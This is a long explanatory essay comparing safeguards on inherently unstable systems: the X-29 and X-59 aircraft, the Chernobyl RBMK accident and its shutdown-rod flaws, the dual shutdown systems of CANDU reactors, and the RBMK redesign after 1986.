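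The X-29's 374 flights without an accident are limited evidence of a low accident rate. By a standard statistical rule, they are compatible with a true rate as high as about one accident in 125 flights. Test programmes also choose their flights carefully, and engineers measured the X-29's margins in the air as part of the programme. Fighter pilots have ejection seats, which changes how much risk an operator may accept. In his 1989 lecture, Stein reported that neither Boeing nor McDonnell Douglas, then the two large American makers of airliners, expected to build an unstable airliner in the near future. Boeing's designers told him that such airliners were unlikely unless they were supersonic.

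The X-59 is a supersonic aircraft that NASA and Lockheed Martin designed to make a quieter sonic boom. Its worst growth rate is about 3.1 per second, roughly half the X-29's. But Grauer found that it was not much easier to control, because its structure starts to bend at about 33 rad/s, which is also around half the X-29's figure. This leaves the controller a narrower band of frequencies to work in, and the lead network that improved the X-29's margins was not available as a simple fix.

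The X-59 project first applied the general military requirements for stability margins, but the aircraft had difficulty meeting them at some of its planned speeds and altitudes. Engineers then set lower requirements for this aircraft and its mission, reasoning that the general ones were meant to cover an aircraft's whole service life. The X-29 had received similar relief, but this time an analysis of the aircraft's actual task supported the lower requirements.

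Grauer applied Stein's formula to the X-59, using an available bandwidth estimated from the hardware, and the results were too optimistic. When he plotted the peak sensitivities instead, they suggested that the aircraft would struggle to meet the traditional requirements. But a given peak guarantees only a minimum margin, and the actual margin can be much larger. To check the margins directly, engineers used a detailed simulation to derive a separate linear model at each of 1,303 combinations of speed, altitude, weight and configuration. Grauer examined 203 of these models, including the most unstable cases, and judged their margins acceptable. He still recommends Stein's calculation for understanding what limits a design, but prefers detailed models and repeated simulations with randomly varied conditions for deciding whether a particular controller is good enough.

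## How the Chernobyl reactor ran away despite its shutdown system

Engineers modelled the X-59 in more than a thousand flight conditions, but the designers of the Chernobyl reactor had neither calculated nor measured its feedback below half power. The reactor was running at about 6 per cent of full power just before it exploded on 26 April 1986. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues concluded from the accident that add-on safeguards can never be enough for an inherently unsafe design. Whether the accident supports that conclusion depends on what failed.

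The most detailed evidence is in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7 after the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which wrote it. INSAG-7 revises the group's first report, INSAG-1 (1986), and includes as an annex a 1991 study by a Soviet commission under N. A. Shteynberg that compared the reactor with the Soviet safety rules of its day.

### Why the feedback changed sign with power

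The RBMK-1000 was a cylinder of graphite blocks 11.8 metres across and 7 metres high, with nearly 1,700 vertical pressure tubes running through it. Most of the tubes held uranium fuel. Water entered at the bottom, began to boil as it rose and left at the top as a mixture of water and steam. Drums separated out the steam, which drove two turbines. At full power the reactor produced 3,200 megawatts (MW) of heat, and the turbines turned about 1,000 MW of this into electricity.

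Boiling raised the RBMK's reactivity, the Doppler effect lowered it, and the power level determined which effect was larger. At the reactor's working pressure, steam is about 20 times less dense than water, so the first small amount of steam displaces much more water than later amounts do. In the simple model of Mercier and Borysenko, boiling adds 117 pcm of reactivity as power rises from zero to 160 MW, but only 9 pcm as it rises from 3,040 to 3,200 MW. The Doppler effect removes 50 pcm in each case. The net feedback is therefore positive below about 762 MW and negative above it.

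The power level at which an RBMK's net feedback turned from positive to negative rose as the fuel aged. A new RBMK had about 240 fixed absorbers among its fuel, and losing all its water would have slightly reduced reactivity. As the fuel burned up, operators removed the absorbers to keep the reaction going, which made the fuel last longer and the electricity cheaper. By the time an RBMK was refuelling steadily, losing all its water would have added reactivity of four to five times the delayed-neutron fraction, enough to take it well past prompt criticality. Unit 4 at Chernobyl had one fixed absorber left. Measurements at other RBMKs with a void effect this large found slightly positive net feedback even above half power. But the Chernobyl staff had measured their reactor's feedback close to full power, where it was negative, and they used that figure in their daily work.

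The core was also so large that distant parts barely influenced each other, and operators had to balance its power almost as if they were running several reactors at once. Below 10 per cent of full power, they had to do this without the detectors inside the core. The detectors outside it were all at mid-height, so they could not show whether the power was concentrated at the top or the bottom. According to the IAEA, an operator in these conditions might have to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour, guided mostly by experience and intuition.

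### The night of 25 to 26 April

The accident happened during a test of a safeguard. If the plant lost outside electricity, its cooling pumps would need power until the backup diesel generators started, and the designers had proposed drawing that power from a turbine as it slowed down. Earlier tests had failed because the voltage dropped too quickly. Unit 4 had gone into service in December 1983 without a successful test, and the staff planned to try again during a routine shutdown.

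The operators began reducing power at 01:06 on 25 April, and the reactor was at half power before 04:00. At 14:00 they disconnected the emergency core cooling system, as the test plan required. The controller of the Kiev power grid then asked them to keep supplying electricity, so the reactor stayed at half power until 23:10.

Reducing the power also caused xenon poisoning. Fission produces iodine-135, which decays over several hours into xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. At steady power, neutrons destroy xenon about as fast as it forms. When power falls, fewer neutrons are available to destroy it, but the iodine already in the fuel keeps decaying, so xenon builds up and reactivity falls. Operators compensate by withdrawing control rods.

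At 00:05 on 26 April, the reactor was at 720 MW, close to the planned level for the test. At 00:28 an operator switched from one automatic control system to another, and power fell to about 30 MW. Nobody has established why. The deep drop let more xenon build up, and the operators had to withdraw many more rods to raise the power again. By 01:03 they had it steady at 200 MW. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge of the test, decided that this was enough to go ahead.

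The operators had blocked the automatic trip that would have shut the reactor down once both turbines stopped. According to David Mosey's account in Nuclear Engineering International, they wanted to be able to repeat the test. They also started the two spare cooling pumps, so all eight were running. The extra flow reduced the steam in the core, which lowered reactivity and led the operators to withdraw still more control rods. The water entering the core was only about 3°C below its boiling point, so a small rise in power could produce a lot of steam.

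At 01:23:04 the operators closed the steam valves to the turbine, and the four pumps it powered began to slow. Over the next 35 seconds, the flow of water fell by 10 to 15 per cent and the amount of steam rose slightly. The automatic control rods kept the power steady. The Shteynberg commission found nothing in the records for this period that required anyone to intervene.

At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Three seconds later, alarms showed that power had passed 530 MW and was rising too fast. Six seconds after that, an alarm for high pressure around the core indicated that a fuel tube had burst. The log for 01:24 records severe shocks and control rods that had stopped before reaching the bottom. Estimates of peak power range from about 100 to 400 times full power. Steam lifted the 2,000-tonne plate above the core, tearing apart the tubes that were still intact.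 Mosey counts two deaths from the explosion and 29 more as an immediate consequence of the accident.

### How the shutdown rods added reactivity

The RBMK had 211 control rods, most of which entered the core from above. Each moved in its own water-filled channel. Water that fills the space left by a withdrawn rod absorbs neutrons, which partly offsets the effect of withdrawing the rod. The designers therefore hung a length of graphite, called a displacer, below the absorbing part of most rods to keep the water out.

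The rod's graphite displacer was shorter than the core. When the rod was fully withdrawn, the displacer sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water at each end. As the rod moved down, absorber replaced water at the top of the core, but graphite replaced water at the bottom. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity at the bottom rose. Engineers call this the positive scram effect.

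The amount of reactivity the control rods added as they entered the core depended on the core's state, and that night almost every condition increased it. Nearly all the rods were at or near the top, so many displacers moved into the bottom of the core at once. Xenon was concentrated in the middle, which left the upper and lower halves running almost as separate reactors, so the absorbers entering at the top did little to restrain the bottom. According to the IAEA, a section of an RBMK core between 0.7 and 2 metres high could sustain a chain reaction by itself, depending on conditions. Later calculations put nearly all the power in the bottom 2 metres within seconds of the operators pressing the shutdown button.

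The rods moved at 0.4 metres per second, so the displacers needed about three seconds to push out the 1.25 metres of water below them. The first alarms came at about then. The extra power boiled more water, and the positive void coefficient spread the power rise from the bottom of the core to the rest. The space around the core could withstand only two tubes bursting at once. When the first few burst, the pressure beneath the cover plate rose and partly lifted it, which jammed the rods about halfway down.

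### Rod speed and doubling time

A rod took 18 seconds to travel from its highest position to its lowest, slowed by the water in its narrow channel. The rods reserved for emergencies were no faster.

Stein estimated from the final rise in power that the instability grew at a rate of 1.5 to 2.0 per second, doubling every 0.35 to 0.46 seconds. Full insertion of the rods took about 40 to 50 doubling times. A shutdown system can stop a power rise before its rods are fully inserted, but only if they start lowering reactivity early, and these rods did not. The Shteynberg commission cited calculations of their effect for different numbers of rods left in the core. With the equivalent of 30 rods in the core, an emergency shutdown quickly and strongly reduced reactivity. With 15, the reduction over the first six seconds was smaller than the delayed-neutron fraction. With 7, the shutdown system added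 reactivity for the first eight seconds, or roughly 17 to 23 of Stein's doubling times.

Stein's estimate is rough because he took it from traces shown at a 1986 seminar, and better models have since replaced that year's Soviet calculations. A later Soviet calculation had power rising to between 31 and 64 times its starting level in 6.5 seconds, an average doubling time of 1.1 to 1.3 seconds. That average includes the slower start, so it may be compatible with Stein's estimate. Even at 1.3 seconds per doubling, the rods would have needed about 14 doubling times to reach the bottom.

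Stein attributes the failure to rods that were too weak and too slow, but omits the positive scram effect, which Soviet experts first acknowledged in 1987. The omission matters because adding more rods of the same design would have increased the system's nominal shutdown capacity while also putting more graphite into the bottom of the core.

### The operational reactivity margin

A written limit on the operational reactivity margin should have kept the reactor out of this state. This margin is the reactivity the core would gain if operators withdrew every rod completely, expressed as a number of standard rods. The operators needed the chief engineer's permission to run with a margin below 26 rods, and they had to shut the reactor down if it fell to 15. A calculation made after the accident from the plant's recorded data put the margin at 8 rods just before the test.

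Stein asked why the plant's designers had been content with "paper regulations" when they could have insisted on reliable hardware. He was referring to a ban on running below 700 MW, which turned out not to exist. But his criticism applies well to the reactivity margin.

The control room had no instrument that showed the margin directly. A computer about 50 metres from the operators' desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it from some 4,000 measurements, and the computer became unreliable around the time of the test. A margin that was too low triggered neither an alarm nor an automatic shutdown. Xenon could use up the margin without anyone making a new decision. On the morning of 25 April, the computer gave a margin of 13.2 rods, and the operators broke the rule by continuing at half power for hours. They had some reason to distrust the figure, because the program had left out 12 of the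 automatic control rods.

The rulebook also didn't explain what the limit was for. Operators believed they needed rods in the core to even out its power. They did not know that a low margin made the void coefficient more positive and could turn an emergency shutdown into a power surge. Ordinary practice would not have warned them, because in many reactors a fully withdrawn rod is a normal reserve for shutting down. The margin was a poor measure of safety anyway, because the same value could describe very different arrangements of rods, and only rods whose tips were already well inside the core could reduce reactivity quickly.

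Worse, the rule required a shutdown when the margin fell too low, and by then shutting down could be the most dangerous thing to do. The Shteynberg commission judged that from about 00:30 on 26 April, the operators probably could not have used the emergency system without damaging the core. It also described how a crew could reach the same position while following the procedures. If the reactor was at full power with a margin of 26 rods and an automatic signal cut its output to 200 or 300 MW, xenon could bring the margin below 15 rods in about an hour. Any shutdown after that might cause the same accident.

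### How the blame moved from operators to design

In Vienna in August 1986, Soviet officials attributed the accident to a very improbable combination of rule violations by the operators, and INSAG-1 largely accepted this account. The officials did not mention the positive scram effect, although engineers had discovered it in 1983 while starting up Unit 4 itself and a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. V. P. Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute, the scientific body responsible for the RBMK, had already blamed the control rods and the void coefficient. He told the institute's director on 1 May, five days after the explosion, and the country's leaders in a letter of 9 May.

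INSAG-7 withdrew or changed most of the specific charges against the operators.

| Charge in INSAG-1 (1986) | Finding in INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|
| Operators broke a rule against running below 700 MW | No such rule existed, though one should have |
| An operator's mistake let power fall to 30 MW | There was no operator error as such, and the cause is unknown |
| Operators blocked a turbine trip that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required this at low power, and the trip might well have destroyed the reactor sooner |
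| Operators broke the rules by disconnecting the emergency core cooling | The chief engineer could approve this and did, and it did not affect the accident |
| Operators disabled the protection against low water in the steam drums | Protection at a lower water level stayed in force |
| Operators let the reactivity margin fall too low | They did, and this was more dangerous than the group had realised |

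Stein also relied on the 1986 account. He wrote that an operator had forgotten to switch on the automatic power control, and that the plant would have survived if nobody had been able to disable the trips. On the later evidence, the turbine trip would have sent the same faulty rods into the core about half a minute earlier.

The advisory group still called the operators' critical actions "most ill judged". It most harshly criticized their decision to change the test on the spot when the reactor was in a very different state from the one planned. It also noted that they had kept the emergency cooling disconnected for hours at half power, which suggested they took such protection lightly. Mosey thinks this emphasis is unfair and doesn't help explain the accident, since the Soviet nuclear industry put electricity production first and had trained its staff accordingly.

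Dyatlov, who went to prison for his part in the accident, replied to INSAG-7 in Nuclear Engineering International in 1995. He thought the shutdown was the cause of the accident, and rejected the group's suggestion that it "may well have been the decisive contributory factor". By his account, the control room was calm and the operator pressed the button because the work was finished. He also denied that the slowing pumps had mattered, because by his estimate they added about 24 pcm of reactivity, which the automatic rods could easily offset.

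Dyatlov had an obvious interest in this version, but the plant's records support much of it. The Shteynberg commission found no rise in power before the operator pressed the shutdown button, and it could not establish why the operator did so. Dyatlov also disputed the group's statement that water was boiling at or near the bottom of the core, saying that at 200 MW it boiled only at the very top. Calculations in the group's annex put the steam in the upper part of the core, which is closer to his account.

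Dyatlov is less convincing on the reactivity margin. He calculated that losing its water would have raised the core's reactivity by 2.5 to 3 per cent even with a margin of 15 rods, and that the fall to 8 rods added only another 0.14 per cent. But this leaves out the margin's effect on the shutdown rods, which lowered reactivity slightly with 15 rods in the core and raised it with 7. He replied that with properly designed rods, no arrangement would have made a shutdown dangerous. That is a fair criticism of the designers, but it doesn't show that the low margin was unimportant on the night of the accident.

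Physicists have disagreed about whether the rods alone could have caused the accident. The institute that designed the RBMK calculated in 1990 that they would have caused local surges too small to damage the fuel, and it proposed that something else, such as a pump failure, must have contributed. Other Soviet institutes calculated that the rods could have destroyed the fuel by themselves. The results are very sensitive to the starting conditions. When one group varied the initial distribution of power by 20 per cent, the number of fuel assemblies reaching the point of destruction changed from 5 to 40. The Shteynberg commission favoured the rod explanation because it matched the recorded data and required no improbable extra event. In 2023, Mercier and Borysenko called the instability at low power one explanation of the accident but not the only one.

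When judging safeguards, it matters a good deal whether the shutdown system started the runaway or failed to stop it. The advisory group nevertheless doubted that the exact trigger mattered, because several other faults could have started a similar runaway.

### Whether a better safeguard could have worked

The accident shows that safeguards sometimes fail. It would show that no safeguard could have worked only if a fast, correctly designed one had failed, and Unit 4 did not have one. Its shutdown rods were slow and at first increased reactivity, and the limit meant to keep them effective depended on a number the operators couldn't see.

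Some evidence also suggests that outside control was possible. Stein's growth rate for the reactor is a quarter to a third of the X-29's, and he compared controlling the reactor to balancing a stick about 3 metres long, which a person can do. The ordinary control system held the reactor at 200 MW for 20 minutes and coped with the slowing pumps.

Engineers had already proposed most of the remedies. After an accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975, a Soviet commission recommended a faster shutdown system, redesigned rods and a smaller void coefficient. After the 1983 discovery, the chief design engineer proposed that operators should never fully withdraw more than 150 rods, but nobody added this limit to the operating rules. The shutdown system had also appeared to work in the past. Dyatlov reported that operators had sometimes seen high-power alarms just after an emergency shutdown and had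 dismissed them as false. He came to believe that the rods had caused real power surges, which the slower recording instruments had missed.

The faults in the rods and the instability of the core arguably had the same origin. The designers had calculated that if the core lost all its water, reactivity would rise at first and then fall until the reactor shut itself down, so they did not design the shutdown rods to deal with a loss of water. Later calculations showed that reactivity would keep rising, to about five times the delayed-neutron fraction. In a reactor with negative feedback, a similar mistake would probably have done less harm, because the feedback would have counteracted the power rise whether or not the designers had understood it. This is a good reason to distrust safeguards on a poorly understood unstable machine, but it does not rule out a safeguard built on correct calculations.

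The comparison with aircraft is also limited because the growth rate of the RBMK's power increased as more water boiled. In an unstable aircraft near its operating point, a disturbance's growth rate stays about the same as the disturbance gets larger. If a prompt neutron in the RBMK lived for about a millisecond, as in Fermi's pile, adding reactivity equal to five times the delayed-neutron fraction would have doubled the power roughly every thirtieth of a second, too fast for any mechanical rod to catch up. A shutdown system would have had to act while the steam was still forming. The Shteynberg commission also cited calculations that a break in a large coolant pipe could have caused an equally serious accident.

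Faster rods could make the reactor safe only if boiling added little enough reactivity for them to overcome. After the accident, Soviet engineers added a shutdown system that acts in less than 2.5 seconds, and they changed the fuel and absorbers to reduce the void coefficient.

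## Reactors that keep some positive feedback: CANDU and the modified RBMK

Canada's CANDU reactors also gain reactivity when they lose coolant. Their designers knew this from the start, left the void coefficient positive, and built shutdown systems fast enough to counter it. The CANDU is therefore the best evidence from reactors that add-on safeguards can be enough. Soviet engineers changed both the feedback and the shutdown system in the surviving RBMKs.

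### Why a CANDU gains reactivity when it loses coolant

A CANDU uses heavy water as both moderator and coolant but keeps the two apart. Hot coolant flows under pressure over the fuel inside horizontal tubes that pass through a large tank of cool moderator at low pressure. Heavy water absorbs so few neutrons that the reactor can run on natural uranium, which meant Canada did not have to import enriched fuel.

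Boiling raises reactivity in an RBMK mainly by removing water that absorbs neutrons. In a CANDU, the heavy water coolant absorbs too few neutrons for this to matter much, and *CANDU Void Reactivity* (Rouben, 2005) attributes the positive coefficient to changes in neutron energies. Most neutrons pass through the energies at which uranium-238 captures them while they are in the moderator, away from the fuel, but the coolant slows some neutrons to those energies beside the fuel. Losing the coolant therefore raises reactivity in two ways, because uranium-238 captures fewer neutrons and more neutrons split nuclei while still fast.

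Plutonium partly offsets this. Hot coolant speeds up some of the slow neutrons returning to the fuel, and plutonium-239 fissions especially readily at one of these slightly higher energies. Losing the coolant removes those extra fissions. Since plutonium builds up as the fuel burns, a CANDU's void effect shrinks as its first load of fuel ages, whereas an RBMK's grew.

Rouben estimates that losing all the coolant adds 1,500 to 1,800 pcm of reactivity with fresh fuel and 1,000 to 1,200 pcm once the reactor is refuelling steadily. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which designed the CANDU, gave a delayed-neutron fraction of about 600 pcm for the CANDU 3, a small model it hoped to sell in the United States. The figure comes from slides attached to *Summary of Meeting Held with AECLT* (1994), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) record. Because the added reactivity exceeds this fraction,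 losing all the coolant at once would take a CANDU well past prompt criticality.

In normal operation, the positive feedback has little effect. Hotter coolant raises reactivity, but hotter fuel lowers it. AECL reported that the net effect of a change in power on reactivity was close to zero, and measurements at working plants supported this. Operators also refuel a CANDU while it runs, so the core needs little spare reactivity, and no single control device can add more than about a third of the delayed-neutron fraction. AECL concluded that the ordinary control system could easily handle all disturbances in reactivity except those caused by a loss of coolant.

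### A large pipe break, second by second

The worst case is a break in one of the largest cooling pipes. Coolant rushes out, and the water left in the nearby pressure tubes turns to steam. The coolant cannot all escape at once, and many CANDUs have two separate cooling loops, each serving half the core, so a break empties only one of them. Rouben gives a typical reactivity rise of 400 to 500 pcm in the first second for these reactors and about 600 pcm for those at the Bruce station in Ontario. Even the Bruce reactors only approach prompt criticality in that time.

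The control system is far too slow to cancel this. In the CANDU 3 design, the rods that make routine power adjustments could change reactivity by at most 12 pcm per second.

The growth equation used for Fermi's pile averages prompt and delayed neutrons together. Rouben, in *Large-LOCA Calculations in CANDU*, warns that such an average is not accurate enough here, because the delayed neutrons from the extra fissions have not arrived yet. A better equation separates the two:

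dn/dt = ((ρ − β)/Λ)n + D

Here n is the reactor's power, ρ is reactivity, β is the delayed-neutron fraction and Λ is roughly the lifetime of a prompt neutron. D is the contribution of delayed neutrons, which stays near its earlier value, (β/Λ)n₀, for the first second or so.

If the break instantly added 500 pcm of reactivity and β were 600 pcm, power would rise towards six times its starting level. Most of that rise would take Λ/(β − ρ), where Λ is the neutron lifetime and ρ is the added reactivity. AECL gave lifetimes of 0.9 milliseconds for a heavy-water core and 0.03 milliseconds for an ordinary-water one. With the longer lifetime, power would roughly triple in half a second, whereas with the shorter one it would reach nearly six times its starting level within a tenth of a second, before any rod had moved far. In a real break the reactivity builds up gradually, so the early rise is slower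 in both cases.

The long neutron lifetime also slows the power rise if reactivity goes somewhat beyond prompt criticality. At 100 pcm past that threshold, power would double about every 0.6 seconds in the heavy-water core, compared with every 0.02 seconds in the ordinary-water core. But a long lifetime is not enough by itself. Graphite also gives neutrons a long lifetime, and power in the RBMK at Chernobyl still rose out of control because the reactor's void effect was several times the delayed-neutron fraction.

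Detectors in and around the core trip the shutdown system when power is too high or rising too fast. For the CANDU 3, AECL set the rate limits for the first and second shutdown systems at 10 and 15 per cent per second, so a power pulse of this size would cross both almost at once. Rouben writes that one of the systems has to act within about a second.

The first system inserts at least 8,000 pcm of negative reactivity within about 1.5 seconds, even with two of its rods missing. That is at least 13 times what the break added in the first second. By the equation above, fission power then falls to less than a tenth of its original level, and the remaining problem is decay heat. AECL required shutdown within about two seconds. In calculations where both systems acted a few seconds late, fuel or its cladding reached melting temperature before emergency cooling began.

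The break itself causes most of the early voiding, so engineers can calculate the most reactivity a shutdown system has to overcome. If nothing stopped the power pulse, it would boil more coolant, as happened in the RBMK, but the shutdown systems are meant to act before then.

### The two shutdown systems

The first system drops neutron-absorbing rods into the moderator tank from above. Electric clutches hold the rods up and release them on a trip signal or a loss of power, and springs speed their fall. The second uses compressed helium to inject a liquid containing gadolinium, a very strong neutron absorber, into the moderator through nozzles. Both would belong to the IAEA's category D.

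Both CANDU shutdown systems also work in the low-pressure moderator, outside the pressure tubes. Unlike at Chernobyl, the rods are therefore protected from being ejected or held up by a rush of water from a burst cooling pipe.

Canadian rules require each of the two shutdown systems to be able to shut the reactor down alone in every accident the plant is designed for. The two have to use different methods and, as far as practicable, share no equipment with each other or with the control system. AECL put them in separate locations, with separate power supplies and instruments from different suppliers. For most serious faults, each system must also monitor two different measurements, such as neutron power and coolant pressure, either of which would trigger it. The regulators added this requirement in case the accident analysis was incomplete.

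Each system may be unavailable for no more than a thousandth of the time, or about nine hours a year. Real emergencies are too rare to show whether a system meets this limit. By the statistical rule applied earlier to the X-29's flights, a system would have to work about 3,000 times in a row to support a failure rate below one in a thousand. Operators therefore test the parts separately while the reactor is running. For example, they can apply a false pressure to a sensor and check that its measuring channel trips. Each system has three channels and acts only when at least two trip, so tripping one does not shut down the reactor. Engineers combine the results of overlapping tests in a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures could disable the whole system.

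The resulting figure is only as accurate as the fault tree, and it applies to each system separately. The chance that both systems fail together depends on whether they share a weakness, and testing them one at a time may not reveal it.

An incident at Cernavoda 1, a CANDU in Romania, shows why the second shutdown system has to be independent of the control system. On 5 January 2001, pumps failed in the system that controls power by moving water in and out of compartments in the core, but the second shutdown system still tripped the reactor. Schwanke later examined whether an automatic power reduction would have been enough, in *Effectiveness of Setback in Liquid Zone Control Pump Failures*, so the trip may not have been essential. No CANDU has had the large pipe break that its shutdown systems are mainly designed for, so the evidence for that case comes from calculations and component tests.

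### The NRX accident and the separation rule

Canadian engineers learned to separate shutdown from control after a 1952 accident at NRX, a research reactor at Chalk River, Ontario. NRX had 12 shutdown rods, but the staff had converted seven of them to control the reactor as well. The rods had a history of malfunctions and false trips.

During a low-power experiment, staff mishandled the air supply to six rods that were supposed to stay in the core, and the rods rose out. An operator closed the valves responsible, but the rods did not go all the way back in. Then an operator mistakenly drove out another group of rods kept as a safeguard. Fuel melted in 22 places, and hydrogen may have burned. The power surge ended when a few fuel channels burst and the heavy water was drained from the reactor.

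The investigators concluded that shutdown equipment must be independent of control equipment, simple enough to be reliable, and always ready to act. The last requirement meant keeping some rods up and ready to fall even when the reactor was shut down, contrary to the common view that a reactor was safest with every available absorber in the core. W. B. Lewis, who led research at Chalk River, pointed out in 1953 that if all the rods were already in, none would be left to counter an unexpected rise in reactivity. In 1956 engineers replaced the complicated insertion mechanism with the spring-assisted drop that CANDUs still use.

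Designers added the second shutdown system in response to a later rule. Canadian regulators asked them to assume that a serious fault could coincide with the complete failure of any one safety system. If a reactor had only one means of rapid shutdown, designers had to show what would happen if it failed during such a fault. A second system removed the need for this analysis, which AECL considered speculative, and AECL thought it also made the reactor safer in practice. Regulators later made two systems compulsory.

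The four oldest units at Pickering, near Toronto, predated that requirement. Their only fast shutdown system was the falling rods, and the backup, draining the moderator, was slower. Their safety therefore depended more on predictions of what would happen if the rods failed. Engineers who later reviewed a 1987 analysis of such a failure judged that its assumptions were still cautious enough.

AECL argued that a CANDU contains a "fuse" in case neither shutdown system works after a large break. A few pressure tubes would overheat and burst, and steam would push moderator away from the fuel. Losing moderator lowers reactivity, so the reaction would stop. This is inherent negative feedback, but it takes effect only after part of the core is wrecked, and AECL expected significant melting of fuel. When AECL met the NRC in 1994, nobody had made a full estimate of accident probabilities for the CANDU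 3.

### Ageing reactors and smaller margins

A shutdown system that is fast enough for a new reactor may have less margin as the reactor ages. Years of neutron bombardment widen a CANDU's pressure tubes, so they hold more coolant and the void effect grows. Younis, Soedijono and colleagues simulated large breaks in a CANDU with widened tubes to check whether the falling rods would still be effective enough.

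The tubes also get longer, which creates another hazard in some reactors. Coolant normally pushes the row of fuel bundles towards the outlet end of each tube, and in a longer tube part of the row can sit outside the core. A break on the inlet side can reverse the forces and push that part back in. According to *The Fuel String Relocation Effect*, engineers identified this in March 1993 as a source of sudden positive reactivity at Bruce and Darlington, where operators load new fuel against the direction of flow. As a result, Bruce had to run at reduced power. The first Bruce unit had started up in the 1970s, so an important contribution to the worst accident had gone unrecognised for well over a decade.

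Analysts leave room for errors of this kind by making pessimistic assumptions. In the studies that Rouben describes, they may assume that shutdown begins only at the second trip signal, that all three channels must agree when two are enough, and that two neighbouring rods fail to fall. They may also assume that the other rods fall more slowly than they did in tests and that the coolant starts at the lowest purity the licence allows. These allowances can cover a moderate error, but no one can be sure beforehand that they will cover an unforeseen effect.

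The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the national regulator, is more confident. Its *Positive Void Coefficient of Reactivity and CANDUs* (2015) points out that CANDUs had operated safely for more than 35 years, and that Chernobyl had only one shutdown system and partial containment. In a CNSC video, one of its directors says that the two shutdown systems "completely eliminate that problem". That is too strong, since the coefficient stays positive and at least one system still has to work within about two seconds. The regulator's claim that the feature is well understood is better supported, although the 1993 discovery shows that its consequences were not always well understood.

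Changing the fuel would reduce the hazard itself. Dastur, Chan and Bowslaugh (1992), in *The Use of Depleted Uranium for the Reduction of Void Reactivity*, reported that a neutron absorber in the inner part of each fuel bundle could reduce or eliminate the void effect. Rouben's account of neutron movement suggests why. When coolant is lost, the number of neutrons rises in the fuel and falls in the moderator, so an absorber in the fuel captures more of them, while one dissolved in the moderator captures fewer and makes the void effect worse. But the fuel then needs extra uranium-235 to make up for the absorber, so the reactor can no longer run on natural uranium alone.

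AECL went further with its Advanced CANDU Reactor, which it never built. The company planned to use ordinary water as coolant, enriched fuel and more closely spaced tubes, and aimed for a slightly negative void coefficient. This goal suggests that even the CANDU's designers saw advantages in removing the positive feedback, whether for safety, cost or easier licensing abroad.

### What American and Canadian rules ask for

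The NRC's General Design Criterion 11 covers how the core behaves before any safeguard acts. When a reactor is producing power, the net effect of its prompt inherent feedback should tend to counter a rapid rise in reactivity. The Canadian rule allows positive feedback but regulates how well the safeguards perform, requiring two shutdown systems that can each overcome it.

A CANDU did not clearly fail the American test. Its fuel-temperature feedback is prompt and negative, and its overall feedback in normal operation is close to zero. But a study for the NRC identified eleven regulatory issues with the CANDU 3, including its power coefficient and the American rule on accidents in which the reactor fails to shut down.

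In *Issues Pertaining to the Advanced Reactor (PRISM, MHTGR, and PIUS)* (1993), the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards agreed with the NRC's staff that the void coefficient was a significant concern but should not necessarily disqualify a design. The applicant would have to show that the resulting accidents were acceptable or that other features could deal with them. The committee also told the staff to define "acceptable". Chilk (1993), in *SECY-93-092*, recorded that the commissioners approved this position and agreed that AECL need not build a prototype first.

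AECL also argued that the CANDU's positive coefficient had advantages. A sudden rush of cold water or a collapse of steam bubbles raises the power in a reactor with negative coolant feedback. In a CANDU, cold water, a broken steam pipe or the sudden closing of a turbine valve lowers reactivity. So changing the sign of the coefficient would remove some accidents and make others worse, although a large loss of coolant is the most demanding of these accidents for a CANDU.

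In December 1994, a committee reviewing research for the NRC (1994) still listed the void coefficient, digital controls and refuelling during operation among the CANDU 3's fundamental issues. In a letter that month, NRC (1994) staff told AECL's American company that its application was incomplete, although limited work on void reactivity and shutdown reliability would continue. AECL later dropped the application, and the NRC never gave a final verdict on the design.

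### What changed in the RBMK

RBMK operators could change what was in the core, although they could not rebuild their reactors with a different moderator. The World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors* describes the main changes made after the 1986 accident.

| Change | Before | After | What it altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed absorbers in the core | 1 in Chernobyl's Unit 4 | 80 to 90 | Feedback |
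| Uranium-235 in the fuel | 2 per cent | 2.4 per cent | Feedback, by making up for the absorbers |
| Operational reactivity margin | 26 to 30 rods | 43 to 48 rods | Feedback and safeguard |
| Control rods | Water below the graphite when fully withdrawn | No water left at the bottom of the core | Safeguard |
| Time to insert the rods | 18 seconds | 12 seconds | Safeguard |
| Fast shutdown system | None | 24 rods that act in under 2.5 seconds | Safeguard |

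Engineers also gave control-room operators a calculated value of the reactivity margin and made it impossible to bypass the emergency systems while the reactor was running.

The void effect fell from four or five times the delayed-neutron fraction to about equal to it. The fixed absorbers reduce the effect because they take up neutrons that the water would otherwise absorb, so losing the water makes less difference. The larger reactivity margin works in a similar way by keeping more rods in the core, but it still depends on operators following a limit, while the fixed absorbers do not.

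The fast system's rods insert negative reactivity of at least twice the delayed-neutron fraction. If the old core had lost all its water, these rods would still have left surplus reactivity of two to three times the delayed-neutron fraction, far beyond prompt criticality. In the modified core, they more than cancel the void effect. The fast system can therefore cope with a complete loss of water only because engineers also changed the feedback. The modified core may also need the fast system, because losing all its water would still bring it to about the threshold of prompt criticality, and ordinary rods, which take 12 seconds to insert, might be too slow.

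The change in feedback probably also stabilised the reactor at low power. In Mercier and Borysenko's model, boiling added 117 pcm of reactivity over the first 160 MW, while the Doppler effect removed only 50 pcm. If the boiling term shrank in proportion to the total void effect, it would now add only about 23 to 29 pcm, and the net feedback would be negative at every power level. The estimate is rough because the new absorbers and fuel may have changed how the effect is distributed. But it suggests that the modified RBMK, despite its positive void coefficient, may no longer be an unstable design in normal operation.

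The new control rods may matter more than the smaller void coefficient for preventing a repeat of the 1986 accident. If the positive scram effect started the runaway, removing the water below the rods' graphite sections would have prevented it even with the old void coefficient. If something else started it, the plant would have needed both the smaller void coefficient and the faster shutdown.

Soviet engineers tested the fast system at the Ignalina and Leningrad plants in 1987 and 1988 and confirmed its speed. The Russian specialists Afanasieva, Burlakov and colleagues (1993) reported measurements from modified reactors and concluded that another accident of the Chernobyl type was impossible. The changes make that sequence very unlikely, but their conclusion depends on the rods, fuel and operating limits remaining as intended, and it doesn't cover other kinds of accident.

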